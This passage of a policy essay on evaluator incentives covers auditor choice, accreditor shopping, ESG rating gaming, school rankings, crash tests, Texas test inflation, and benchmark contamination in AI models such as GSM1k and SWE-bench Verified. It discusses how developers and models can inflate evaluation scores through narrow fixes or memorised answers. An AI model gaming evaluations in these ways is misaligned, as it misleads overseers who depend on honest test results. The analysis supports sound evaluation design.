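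The regulator's penalties may explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases above 10 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Around three in ten plants also filed no audit report in a given year, and under the old system these seem to have included some of the worst polluters.

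The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and some probably wouldn't work alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee without taking the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors at plants under the old system also seem to have become more accurate after a recheck there, presumably because they realized they might be caught. The bonus resembles the payment that Bova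 and colleagues propose for AI auditors, which also depends on what a later check finds.

### Competition among emissions testers

In Gujarat, plants lost the choice of auditor at the same time as other changes to the audits. American vehicle-emissions tests provide evidence on competition by itself. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that some states run their own testing stations, but most leave testing to private firms. It analyzes 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and finds that facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

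Testing stations don't choose their locations at random, and places with many stations might also have newer, cleaner cars. The loss of customers is stronger evidence because it shows why a station might pass a car that should fail. Some drivers may leave out of annoyance rather than to find a more lenient station, but the station's owner still has the same reason to pass their cars next time.

Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to make stations lenient when they can't compete freely on price. If every station charges the same fee, leniency is one of the few ways left to attract customers. Gujarat's reform also fixed the fee, but plants there couldn't choose their auditors. Fixing the fees of AI auditors while letting developers choose among them could lead auditors to compete more on leniency.

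### Colleges that can change accreditors

An accreditor is a private body that certifies colleges or hospitals against its standards, so it is an auditor in the sense used here. American colleges need accreditation before their students can receive federal aid, which exceeded $136 billion in fiscal year 2013, according to the GAO's *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014). The college assesses itself, reviewers visit, and the accreditor decides whether the college meets its standards.

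Even a warning from an accreditor can reduce a college's enrollment. The Conversation's *Student enrollment falls at colleges and universities that are placed on probation* describes research on 847 colleges, which found that enrollment was 5% to 10% lower after an accreditor sanctioned a college. Some of the sanctioned colleges might have lost students anyway, but a college that expects a sanction to reduce enrollment has a reason to prefer a lenient accreditor.

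Most traditional colleges long had little choice of accreditor, because seven regional accreditors each covered their own part of the country. The federal Education Department removed these geographic limits under rules issued in 2019. Regional accreditation had also been considered the best kind, according to Higher Ed Dive, so colleges had a reason to keep it even when alternatives existed.

The Center for American Progress (2016), a think tank, compared ten college accreditors and found large differences in how often they sanctioned colleges and how long the sanctions lasted. National accreditors imposed serious sanctions and withdrew accreditation more often than regional ones. They may have been stricter or overseen weaker colleges, and the number of sanctions doesn't show which.

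A 2022 Florida law, as passed, required public colleges to change accreditors every accreditation cycle. The dispute behind it concerned political control more than teaching quality. SACSCOC, the accreditor for the South, had asked whether state officials were exerting undue influence over two Florida universities, according to New America's *Not so fast!*. Supporters of the law objected that SACSCOC had threatened colleges for following an elected governor's policies, as DFI's *Accreditation Letter to U.S. Department of Education Under Secretary Bergeron* (2025) put it. Florida also challenged the federal accreditation rules, but an appeals court rejected the case in July 2026, according to WFLA Orlando's *Florida Case Against Federal Higher Education Rules Rejected Again* (2026).

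The Biden administration had warned colleges against shopping for accreditors, but in 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for new accreditors, and the Education Department made switching easier. New America's *Trump's Accreditation Guidance Sidesteps Core Higher Ed Safeguards* criticized the department for asking colleges for very little documentation. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the department finalized broader revisions to its accreditation rules on October 29, 2026, with "no substantive changes" from its August draft.

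In 2025, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, announced the Commission for Public Higher Education (CPHE), a new accreditor for public universities. CPHE approved its first institution, Florida Polytechnic University, in October 2026, and at least ten universities in four southern states have told it they intend to apply. *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution* (Blake, 2026) reports that CPHE still lacks federal recognition, so these universities are keeping their existing accreditation for now.

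The new competitor, CPHE, may already be affecting the old accreditor, SACSCOC, which renamed itself the Commission on Colleges and Universities in 2026. The old accreditor will vote on new standards on December 7. The first draft cut the standards from 73 to 31, according to the newsletter *Constant and Rapid Change Within Higher Education* (2026). The current draft gives faculty only "input" into the curriculum instead of primary responsibility for it, and largely drops specific requirements such as having enough full-time faculty. *Accreditation Body Will Soon Vote on Disastrous Proposed Standards* (Rainwater, 2026) argues that the accreditor is weakening its standards so that colleges won't leave for CPHE. The president of Florida Polytechnic, the first institution CPHE approved, co-chaired the committee that wrote the new standards (Rainwater, *Race to the Bottom Continues with Revised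 SACSCOC Accreditation Standards*, 2026).

If Rainwater is right, this is catering, and it began before the competitor could replace the old accreditor for federal aid purposes. But Rainwater was writing for the blog of a professors' association, whose members would lose authority under the new standards. The number of standards is also a poor measure of strictness, since one broad standard can replace several narrow ones. State politicians were also pressing for many of these changes, so the accreditor might have made some of them without a competitor.

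### Escaping a sanction and other reasons to switch

The Office of Senator Schiff (2026), promoting a bill to restrict switching between accreditors, says that some colleges have tried to switch to escape sanctions. There seems to be no count of these attempts. The office also says that switching isn't always a problem, for example when a college's priorities change.

Most of the better-documented cases are different. Florida's law applied to public colleges whether or not they were in trouble. Robinson and Klebs's *On to the Next* describes how colleges accredited by the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools had to find another accreditor when the Education Department ended its recognition of the council. The universities applying to CPHE remain under their old accreditor's oversight.

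For-profit companies once avoided the accreditation process more directly, by buying struggling colleges that were already accredited. Scott (2010), in *Officials cracking down on accreditation shopping*, reported that Dana College in Nebraska closed after investors learned it would lose its accreditation and backed out of buying it. The investors had tried to avoid an evaluation without looking for a more lenient accreditor.

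Nobody has shown that these changes have made colleges worse. CPHE is too new to judge, and Ithaka S+R's *Overseeing the Overseers* notes that there is little systematic evidence on how accreditation affects colleges or students. Veterans Education Success predicts a race to the bottom because colleges must have accreditation but gain no prestige from choosing a particular accreditor. This prediction fits Lerner and Tirole's model.

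The Texas Public Policy Foundation replies that the existing accreditors behave like a cartel, since very few colleges ever lose accreditation and very few new ones get it. That is a fair reason to doubt that standards were high before competition arrived. But if an accreditor rarely removes colleges when it has no competitors, it will hardly become stricter when colleges can threaten to leave. Competition would have to improve oversight in some other way, such as through accreditors that judge colleges by their results. Third Way's *So you want to be an accreditor* points out that accreditors claiming to focus on results need to set clear requirements for them, such as minimum graduation rates.

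### Do patients do better under one accreditor?

With hospitals, researchers can test more directly whether the choice of accreditor matters, because they can compare patient outcomes. A hospital needs approval from a recognized accreditor or a state inspector to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. About three-quarters of hospitals pay an accreditor. The Joint Commission has over 80% of the market and inspects hospitals every 18 to 36 months. Its newer competitor, DNV, inspects them every year.

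*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covers about 4.2 million hospital admissions. For patients with common medical conditions, the 30-day death rate was 10.1% at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 10.3% at hospitals with other accreditors, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups, and readmission rates were nearly identical.

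The Joint Commission objected to the study, mainly because it also compared accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones, 93% of which had fewer than 100 beds. That problem matters much less for comparisons between accreditors. The Joint Commission also complained that the researchers hadn't adjusted for how ill patients were, which applies to both comparisons. According to Porter, in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*, the Joint Commission's hospitals had about 3 million of the medical admissions, so even a difference of 0.2 percentage points would amount to 6,000 deaths if the accreditor had caused it. The study can't rule out an effect that small.

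Later comparisons also found few differences. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* (Kato and Zikos, 2022) examined 12 infection and mortality measures at 2,764 hospitals. After adjustment for hospital characteristics, the only remaining difference was slightly higher mortality from chronic lung disease at hospitals accredited by DNV. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV. Of 24 measures, only heart failure mortality differed significantly, at 11.1% for the Joint Commission and 11.7% for DNV. With 24 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result.

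But all six of the disease-specific and surgical death rates in Kayfes's comparison were at least slightly lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals. The six measures come from the same hospitals, so they aren't independent evidence, and Kayfes didn't adjust for differences between the hospitals themselves. The pattern could reflect a small benefit of Joint Commission accreditation or the kinds of hospitals that choose it. Either way, there is no sign that a lenient accreditor was approving a large group of dangerous hospitals.

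One possible reason is that every recognized accreditor has to enforce the same basic federal requirements, which limits how much a hospital can gain by switching. Another is that none of the accreditors affects patients much. Lam and colleagues note that inspections focus on a hospital's facilities and procedures more than on its results. Accreditation itself may still help patients, even if the choice of accreditor doesn't matter. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of research from several countries, counted 15 studies that found better patient outcomes and 5 that found no benefit.

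### Choice and payment without disagreement

The pollution auditors in Gujarat and the people who rechecked their work measured the same pollutants in the same places, using the same technology and procedures. The false reports came from the auditors' incentives, so a common standard would not have prevented them. Even if every AI auditor used the same safety tests, they could still compete over how honestly they applied them.

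In Gujarat, disagreement was part of the solution because when an auditor and a rechecker got very different results from the same chimney within days of each other, the regulator had good reason to doubt the auditor. In AI, a second team could similarly repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model with the same settings. This should be easier than measuring pollution again, if the developer grants access. It would show whether the auditor ran the tests properly and reported the results honestly, but not whether the tests miss a dangerous ability.

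None of these cases shows what happens when only the source of payment changes. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid auditors and who chose them, the emissions study varied the amount of competition, and hospitals both choose and pay their accreditors without large differences in patient outcomes. The Gujarat experiment therefore supports proposals to assign AI auditors more than proposals that only pay them from a common fund, which would still let developers reward lenient auditors by choosing them again.

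Random assignment would also be harder with a few frontier developers and a few qualified auditors than with hundreds of similar factories. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it surely does at an AI company. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client. And even honest audits changed behavior in Gujarat only at the plants with the most to fear from the regulator. Plants slightly over the limit had less to fear, and an AI developer that can release a model after a bad report is in much the same position.

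## Companies, schools and car makers rated by several bodies at once

An AI developer can't stop outsiders from running a public benchmark on its models or grading it in a safety index, whereas a factory in Gujarat could pick a lenient auditor. Big companies, universities and car makers have long been rated by bodies they can't choose or replace, in some cases by dozens of them. If the only problem with auditors were that clients choose them, these ratings should be much harder to game.

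Rated organizations keep some influence because raters often need their data. *How Business Schools Fuel Our Addiction to Rankings* (Byrne, 2024) reports that most American business schools don't cooperate with the *Financial Times* ranking of master's programs in management, and that several have withdrawn from *Fortune*'s MBA ranking. In 2007, 12 colleges refused to fill in a survey for *U.S. News & World Report*, the magazine that dominates American college rankings. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports that administrators saw little chance that the magazine would stop ranking colleges. The Future of Life Institute still graded the four AI companies that ignored its questionnaire.

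### Scores that rise when they start to count

At least 160 organizations rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) studies one of the leading raters, Sustainalytics. Sustainalytics scores the average company from 0 to 100 on about 60 criteria, such as whether it has a human rights policy, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. It changes the weights from time to time, which gives companies that want a better rating a reason to work on the criteria that have just gained weight. Real work should take a while to show up in the scores.

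Cornaggia and Cornaggia followed 300 companies every month from August 2009 to September 2019, collecting nearly 1.8 million scores. When a criterion's weight rose, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. Each additional percentage point of weight was associated with a score 0.9 points higher, after controls for the company's overall results that month, its usual performance on that criterion and the criterion's general trend. Scores did not fall when weights fell. The effect was most robust for environmental criteria and statistically indistinguishable from zero for governance.

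The response was small, with the average score rising from 46.2 to 47.2 around a typical increase in weight. Many of the criteria are all-or-nothing. If all of them were, a one-point rise could mean that one company in a hundred went from 0 to 100 and the other 99 didn't change.

Sustainalytics sends each company a draft of its rating before publication and asks for comments and new information. Cornaggia and Cornaggia think companies use this step to claim good news on the criteria that have just become important. The effect was largest for criteria that measure preparedness, many of which require only a written policy on a topic such as money laundering. It was also larger for companies with more ESG-minded shareholders or more European sales, although neither pattern was strong.

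To see whether companies had changed their behavior, the researchers looked at news reports of scandals and at the toxic chemicals that companies report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The part of the scores that moved with the weights didn't predict fewer scandals over the next year. It predicted almost nothing about toxic chemicals over two years, apart from tiny reductions in the amounts treated or transferred off-site.

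These two tests are weaker than they look. Cornaggia and Cornaggia isolated the weight-driven part of each score by predicting the score from its weight alone, so that part is just the weight on a different scale. The tests therefore measure whether companies behave better when the weight is higher. Even a real improvement of one point on one criterion out of 60 would hardly change the number of scandals. The timing is better evidence, because any company can send a document within the month but few can clean up a factory that quickly.

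A company can submit a document without gaming its rating, though. It may have had a human rights policy for years and sent it in only when a rater started counting it. Its score would then become more accurate, but its scandal and pollution figures would look the same as if it had written the policy the week before, so the study can't distinguish the two cases.

Sustainalytics may also have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight, and scores did become more volatile at those times. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that rescoring should lower scores as often as it raises them, whereas the scores mostly rose. But if analysts give a zero when they find no evidence of a policy, looking harder at a criterion will tend to raise scores. *Bloomberg Businessweek* examined 155 upgrades by another rater, MSCI, and concluded that up to half of the companies were upgraded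 only because of changes in method. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite this to support their conclusion, but it is evidence about the rater's behavior at least as much as the companies'.

They also considered whether Sustainalytics catered to companies by choosing criteria that flattered them. Scores on dropped criteria averaged 61.5 in their last month, while scores on new criteria averaged 47.6 in their first. If Sustainalytics had dropped criteria because companies did badly on them, the scores should have been low or falling before the change. This is good evidence that Sustainalytics didn't choose its criteria to flatter companies. It is much weaker evidence about whether individual analysts gave way when talking to companies, and Sustainalytics' head of ESG research has written that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view."

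Based on the study, scores very likely moved without any change in what companies did that month. It is unknown how much of the movement was due to gaming rather than late disclosure or rescoring.

The response is still surprising, because Sustainalytics was one of many raters that disagreed with one another. Cornaggia and Cornaggia mention a model by Azarmsa and Shapiro in which such disagreement can lead companies to put too little effort into real improvement. The response could still be consistent with that model. A company that gains only a little from one rater's opinion may write a new policy document but not install a new filtration system. Disagreement would then remove the incentive for expensive improvements first, leaving the incentive for cheap ones.

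An audience that combines the ratings may be better informed than one that relies on a single rater. According to Cornaggia and Cornaggia, Serafeim and Yoon found that the consensus of several ESG raters predicted later news about companies, while individual raters didn't always predict it, particularly when they disagreed a lot. This fits the argument for averaging in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model.

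### What managers do with the questionnaires

Interviews can show how managers react to yet another questionnaire, which scores can't. For *The Politics of Reactivity* (2020), Slager and Gond conducted 63 interviews with 75 managers at 60 companies. The most common response was to complain about the workload. Some managers also contested the ratings, arguing that the method was poor or didn't suit their company. Managers of conglomerates were especially likely to object that raters had put their company in the wrong sector.

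Other companies practiced a form of evaluator shopping, even though they couldn't choose who rated them. They decided which questionnaires to answer based on who used the rating and how well they expected to do. One manager described giving limited information when a criterion seemed irrelevant and the company had no accurate data, which was cheaper than collecting it. Several companies publicized only the parts of a rating on which they beat their competitors.

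Managers also used ratings inside the company, bad ones to argue for more resources and good ones to keep what they had. The economic models leave this out because they treat a company as a single agent. At an AI developer, a safety team that has been asking for more staff could take a failing grade to its executives even if no customer had noticed it.

Slager and Gond found that 45% of cases combined contesting ratings with using them internally, and that 45% combined grumbling with cherry-picking. So constructive and cynical responses were about equally common. These figures depend on what managers were willing to admit, and the study had no comparison group of companies with only one rater.

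### One law school ranking, several for business schools

American professional schools come closer to that comparison. U.S. News has almost a monopoly on ranking law schools, while five or six influential publications rank business schools. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland 2007) is based mainly on 140 interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff. Sauder and Espeland also interviewed 30 business school administrators to see what difference several rankings made.

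Law schools had good reason to worry about small changes in rank. Using data from 1993 to 2003, Sauder and Espeland estimated that within the top tier, each step up brought an average of 19 more applications a year. Applications from the best students also predicted a school's future rank, so an accidental drop could become permanent. Accidental changes were common, since a tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank.

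Law schools tried to improve the numbers used to rank them. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for staff at other schools who might fill in the reputation survey, though one dean put them straight into the recycling. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. According to the Obermann Center (2013), law schools used to count only graduates working in law as employed. A few then began counting any job, including driving a taxi, and almost every school followed to avoid losing ground because they were all competing on a single ranking.

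Business school administrators, like those at law schools, reported moving money around, redesigning jobs and gaming the rankings. In Corley and Gioia's *The Rankings Game*, senior managers at the top 50 American business schools described the process mainly as a game. But Sauder and Espeland's interviewees said that small changes in rank mattered less, that they had more control over their reputations, and that outsiders were somewhat more skeptical of the rankings. These interviewees were also considerably less hostile to rankings than law school administrators were.

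Having several rankings may have made business schools behave better, because the formulas differed a lot. The *Wall Street Journal* used only surveys of employers, the *Financial Times* gave the most weight to graduates' salaries, and U.S. News relied on reputation, admissions and job placement. A school that wanted to do well on all of them would have had to please employers, students and other deans at once, which is hard to do through marketing alone. Pollock, D'Adderio and colleagues, in *Conforming or Transforming?*, likewise argue that an organization facing several rankings can't always respond by conforming to one.

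But the interviews show only that business school administrators felt less pressure, not that their schools taught better or gamed the rankings less. The lower pressure may also have other causes, since business school deans are presumably more comfortable with competition and market measures, as Sauder and Espeland acknowledge. They also warn that interviews can't establish how much of a change is due to rankings.

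Weaker pressure is good if it mainly makes people respond less to noise. Applicants can stop caring whether a school is 31st or 32nd without much harm. The harm comes if they also stop caring about large differences, and the interviews don't show whether they did. The distinction matters a great deal for AI safety because a developer can sensibly ignore a two-point drop on one benchmark, but if it ignores a failing grade because another index gave it a better one, the ratings no longer push it to improve.

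The greater control over reputation looks a lot like evaluator shopping. Espeland and Sauder say that business schools can build their reputations around whichever ranking best suits their philosophy. A school could do this to stay true to its mission or to advertise its best number. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the main web pages of 240 American business schools in 2012 and found that selective advertising was common. Of the schools that mentioned a ranking, 72% left out or blurred something informative. A school in 20th place might call itself "top 20", and the best program in the Northeast might call itself simply a "top-ranked program".

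Schools also cited one evaluator in place of another. *The Princeton Review* published an unordered list of good business schools. None of the top 50 schools in U.S. News mentioned being on it, but 30% of the schools that U.S. News hadn't ranked did. The rankings disagreed enough to make this worthwhile, since the top tens of five rankings included a total of 15 different schools.

Luca and Smith didn't test whether anyone was misled. Applicants could look up every ranking, whereas buyers of a CDO never saw the ratings the bank had suppressed. The best schools were among the least likely to mention their rank, perhaps because everyone already knew it. It is therefore hard to interpret a famous organization's silence about a result.

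More recent evidence suggests that a school can be missing from several rankings without losing much student interest. In *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, Moos (2026) describes research on how 13 rankings and accreditations relate to student interest, which Moos measured by how many applicants sent a school their admission test scores. *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can ‘Lose by Gaining’* (Ethier, 2026) reports that programs could be absent from up to three MBA rankings and still attract strong interest if they did well elsewhere. Schools that relied only on accreditation or their university's general prestige attracted less.

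The analysis covers 144 program-years from 64 schools, out of more than 6,600 in the original data. It identifies combinations that occur together but does not show that one thing causes another. A school that can skip a ranking without harm may be popular for other reasons. Moos advises deans that schools could support or even help create new rankings, because each new one dilutes the power of any single list. An AI developer could follow the same advice by sponsoring another safety benchmark, which would look public-spirited.

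### Testing the other side of the car

Several evaluators can improve a product when each tests something the others miss. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which only the outer quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the car had clipped a tree or a utility pole. The impact misses the car's main front structure, so cars that did well in other crash tests could do badly. IIHS tested the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver.

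Car makers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good". IIHS next crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

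With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and a Nissan Rogue looked different on each side. A Subaru and a Mazda looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side only, which nobody could see. The remaining three had similar structures on both sides.

The rating measured how well a car protected its driver, and drivers were better protected, so this wasn't gaming in the usual sense. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner. But some fixes improved only the driver's side, the only side tested, so customers who thought a good rating applied to the whole car were mistaken.

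IIHS also ran an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of two models, including the RAV4. Both would have earned a good rating, with little difference between the sides. IIHS explains that many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run this test on the right-hand side, where their drivers sit. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so nobody was checking the passenger's side.

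The RAV4 therefore protected both sides where two groups of evaluators tested from opposite directions, but only one side where a single evaluator tested. This is a clear example of overlapping evaluators producing a more robust design, but it involves only two cars, and manufacturers had had many more years to prepare for the older test.

In 2017, IIHS began rating the passenger's side and required an acceptable or good rating for its highest 2018 award. Of the first 13 midsize cars, 10 were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). None had a seriously weak structure. The most common problem was now the airbags, which gave inconsistent protection in five cars. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in April 2018. For 2019, IIHS made the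 passenger-side test a condition of the lower award as well (IIHS, 2018).

Part of this improvement may reflect which cars IIHS tested. The 2017 group consisted of newer midsize cars, not small SUVs, and the two groups of SUVs may not have been the same models. Manufacturers also had plenty of warning. Mays's *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* reports that IIHS had said before 2016 that it expected newly designed cars to protect both sides equally. IIHS also published its passenger-side results 16 months before the first ratings. In The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), IIHS engineer Becky Mueller says that some manufacturers "were paying attention" to the 2016 results, and that many of the new airbags seemed designed to do well both in this test and in one that the government was considering. Some car makers were apparently preparing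 for both evaluators before the government had started testing.

When IIHS tests the strength of a car's roof, it picks a side at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both. According to Mays, it considered doing the same for small overlap crashes, which would have needed only one crash per car, but it added a second rating instead. To make the second rating affordable, IIHS let manufacturers of some cars submit their own video and data and said it would run occasional audit tests (IIHS, 2017). This arrangement resembles the rechecks in Gujarat.

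IIHS changed its tests again for its 2025 awards, replacing the original version of the older test, which nearly every car had long since passed, with an updated one that also covers passengers in the back seat. AI evaluators could likewise keep the danger the same and change how they test for it. If a developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions in English, an evaluator can ask them in Bengali or hide them in a long programming task. A large drop in refusals would show that the developer's fix was as narrow as the RAV4's.

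None of these results measures how many lives the changes saved. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, but Mays notes that a death rate for that seat is hard to calculate because many cars in accidents carry only a driver.

### Texas test scores and the national exam

A second test that nobody has reason to prepare for can also expose gaming of the first. In the 1990s, Texas tested pupils in reading and mathematics with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

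Texas pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam given to samples of pupils nationwide. NAEP reports no results for individual students or schools, so a poor result has no consequences for any one of them. Each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions, which include essays as well as multiple choice, and someone other than the class teacher gives the exam. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains on the two tests, expressing each as a fraction of the standard deviation, the typical spread of pupils' scores. For comparison, smaller classes in Tennessee raised reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

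Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, the national exam, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, about as much as in the country as a whole. Even white pupils, who gained the least on the state test (0.31), gained less than half as much on NAEP. Texas clearly beat the national trend in only one of three comparisons, fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43, but the state test showed much larger gains there too.

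The tests also differed on the gap between black and white pupils, which shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on NAEP was about twice as large as on the state test. A politician could have used the state results to claim success in closing the gap.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after those pupils had taken the state test. They then calculated how well the tests agreed, first about individual students and then about the average scores of schools:

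| Tests compared | Correlation across students | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the outside tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| A state test and an outside test | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Students' scores on the state test correlated reasonably well with their scores on the other tests, but schools' average scores hardly correlated at all. One explanation is that some schools drilled their pupils for the state test more than others did. Good students would still beat weak ones within each school, but a school that drilled hard would raise its whole average on that test alone. Poorer schools did much worse than richer ones on the other tests but about as well on the state mathematics test, as one would expect if poorer schools drilled the most. The 20 schools came from one part of the state and weren't a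 representative sample, so Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalize from them.

Differences between the exams could explain some of the gap in gains. The state test followed Texas's curriculum, so teaching that curriculum well should have produced larger gains on it than on NAEP. Pupils may also have tried less hard on NAEP, though that would affect the gains only if their effort changed over time. Some pupils had nearly perfect scores on the state test, which would have made the racial gap look smaller but would also have hidden some of the improvement. Klein and colleagues don't claim to know why the results differed. Their evidence of drilling comes from other studies, in which Texas teachers reported spending unusually large amounts of class time on test preparation.

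Another team at the research organization RAND had just praised Texas for its NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the two reports. City Journal's *The Texas School Miracle Is for Real* defended the state by arguing that its pupils had made real progress on NAEP itself, including a four-point gain in reading that fell just short of statistical significance. The findings are more compatible than the dispute suggested, because Texas pupils did relatively well on the national exam, especially in mathematics, while the state test exaggerated how much they had improved. Researchers needed NAEP to tell how much of the gain was real.

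Texas wrote new questions every year, which in a sense made each exam a held-out test, but this didn't help much because the state published the old questions and the new ones closely resembled them in format, wording and content. An AI evaluator that refreshes a benchmark with more questions of the same type would have the same problem. Klein and colleagues recommend periodically checking gains with a different test, and judging schools by having outsiders test samples of pupils. NAEP could serve as a check on Texas's scores because no teacher's pay depended on it. If officials had started rewarding schools for their NAEP results, teachers would have had a reason to drill for that exam too, and officials would have needed a third test to check the scores.

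## Machine-learning experiments on optimizing against one test or many

Nobody could rerun the 1990s in Texas with a different exam, but AI researchers can train the same model against one test or several, then check it on a test not used in training. These experiments can also reveal when the training process exploits a test's flaws without anyone intending it to.

A benchmark can become misleading in several ways. Developers can test many versions of a model on it and keep the one that scores best. The benchmark's questions and answers can get into the training data. Developers can also train a model on tasks of the same type and format, without using any of the actual questions.

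### Reusing a test for ten years

The classic study of test reuse is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and for nearly a decade researchers had competed to identify the objects in the same test images. Recht and colleagues built a new test by collecting new photographs from the same website as the originals and giving human labelers the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images.

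Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points from the old ImageNet test to the new one, and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). If the models had only been improving on the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

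fall in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the drop in accuracy caused by tuning models to the old test images. The distribution gap is the drop that occurs if the new images are systematically harder, and sampling error is the difference due to chance in which images are selected. With 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. The models' ranking stayed stable, which is evidence against a large adaptivity gap, so harder images are the most likely cause.

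Small differences in how the photographs were chosen made the test harder. Recht and colleagues recorded how many labelers agreed that each photograph showed the object. When the new photographs had roughly the same level of agreement as the old ones, models scored 12 points lower than on the original test. When the researchers picked the photographs with the most agreement, models scored 2 points higher than on the original. A lower score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless there is good reason to think the tests are equally hard. The study also can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score equally, which would leave their order unchanged.

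This result is less reassuring for language models. Researchers trained the image models on a separate set of photographs, so the test influenced the models only through their scores. Language models train on large amounts of internet text, which may include the test itself.

### Training on the questions

GSM8K is a benchmark of school math problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, and kept it private. They checked that the new problems weren't harder. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, and could barely tell the two sets apart.

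Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems tended to drop more, with a correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. They could still do a lot of the math. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved over half of the new problems.

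Zhang and colleagues think the best models probably avoided a drop because a capable model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. They consider it less likely that the developers kept the benchmark out of the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to remove the benchmark from the training data of just one of its models.

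OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and for a while it was a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the official solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

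OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name missing from the instructions. These flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84%. With the top score already at 80.9%, remembering the answers may be one of the few ways left to gain points. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same.

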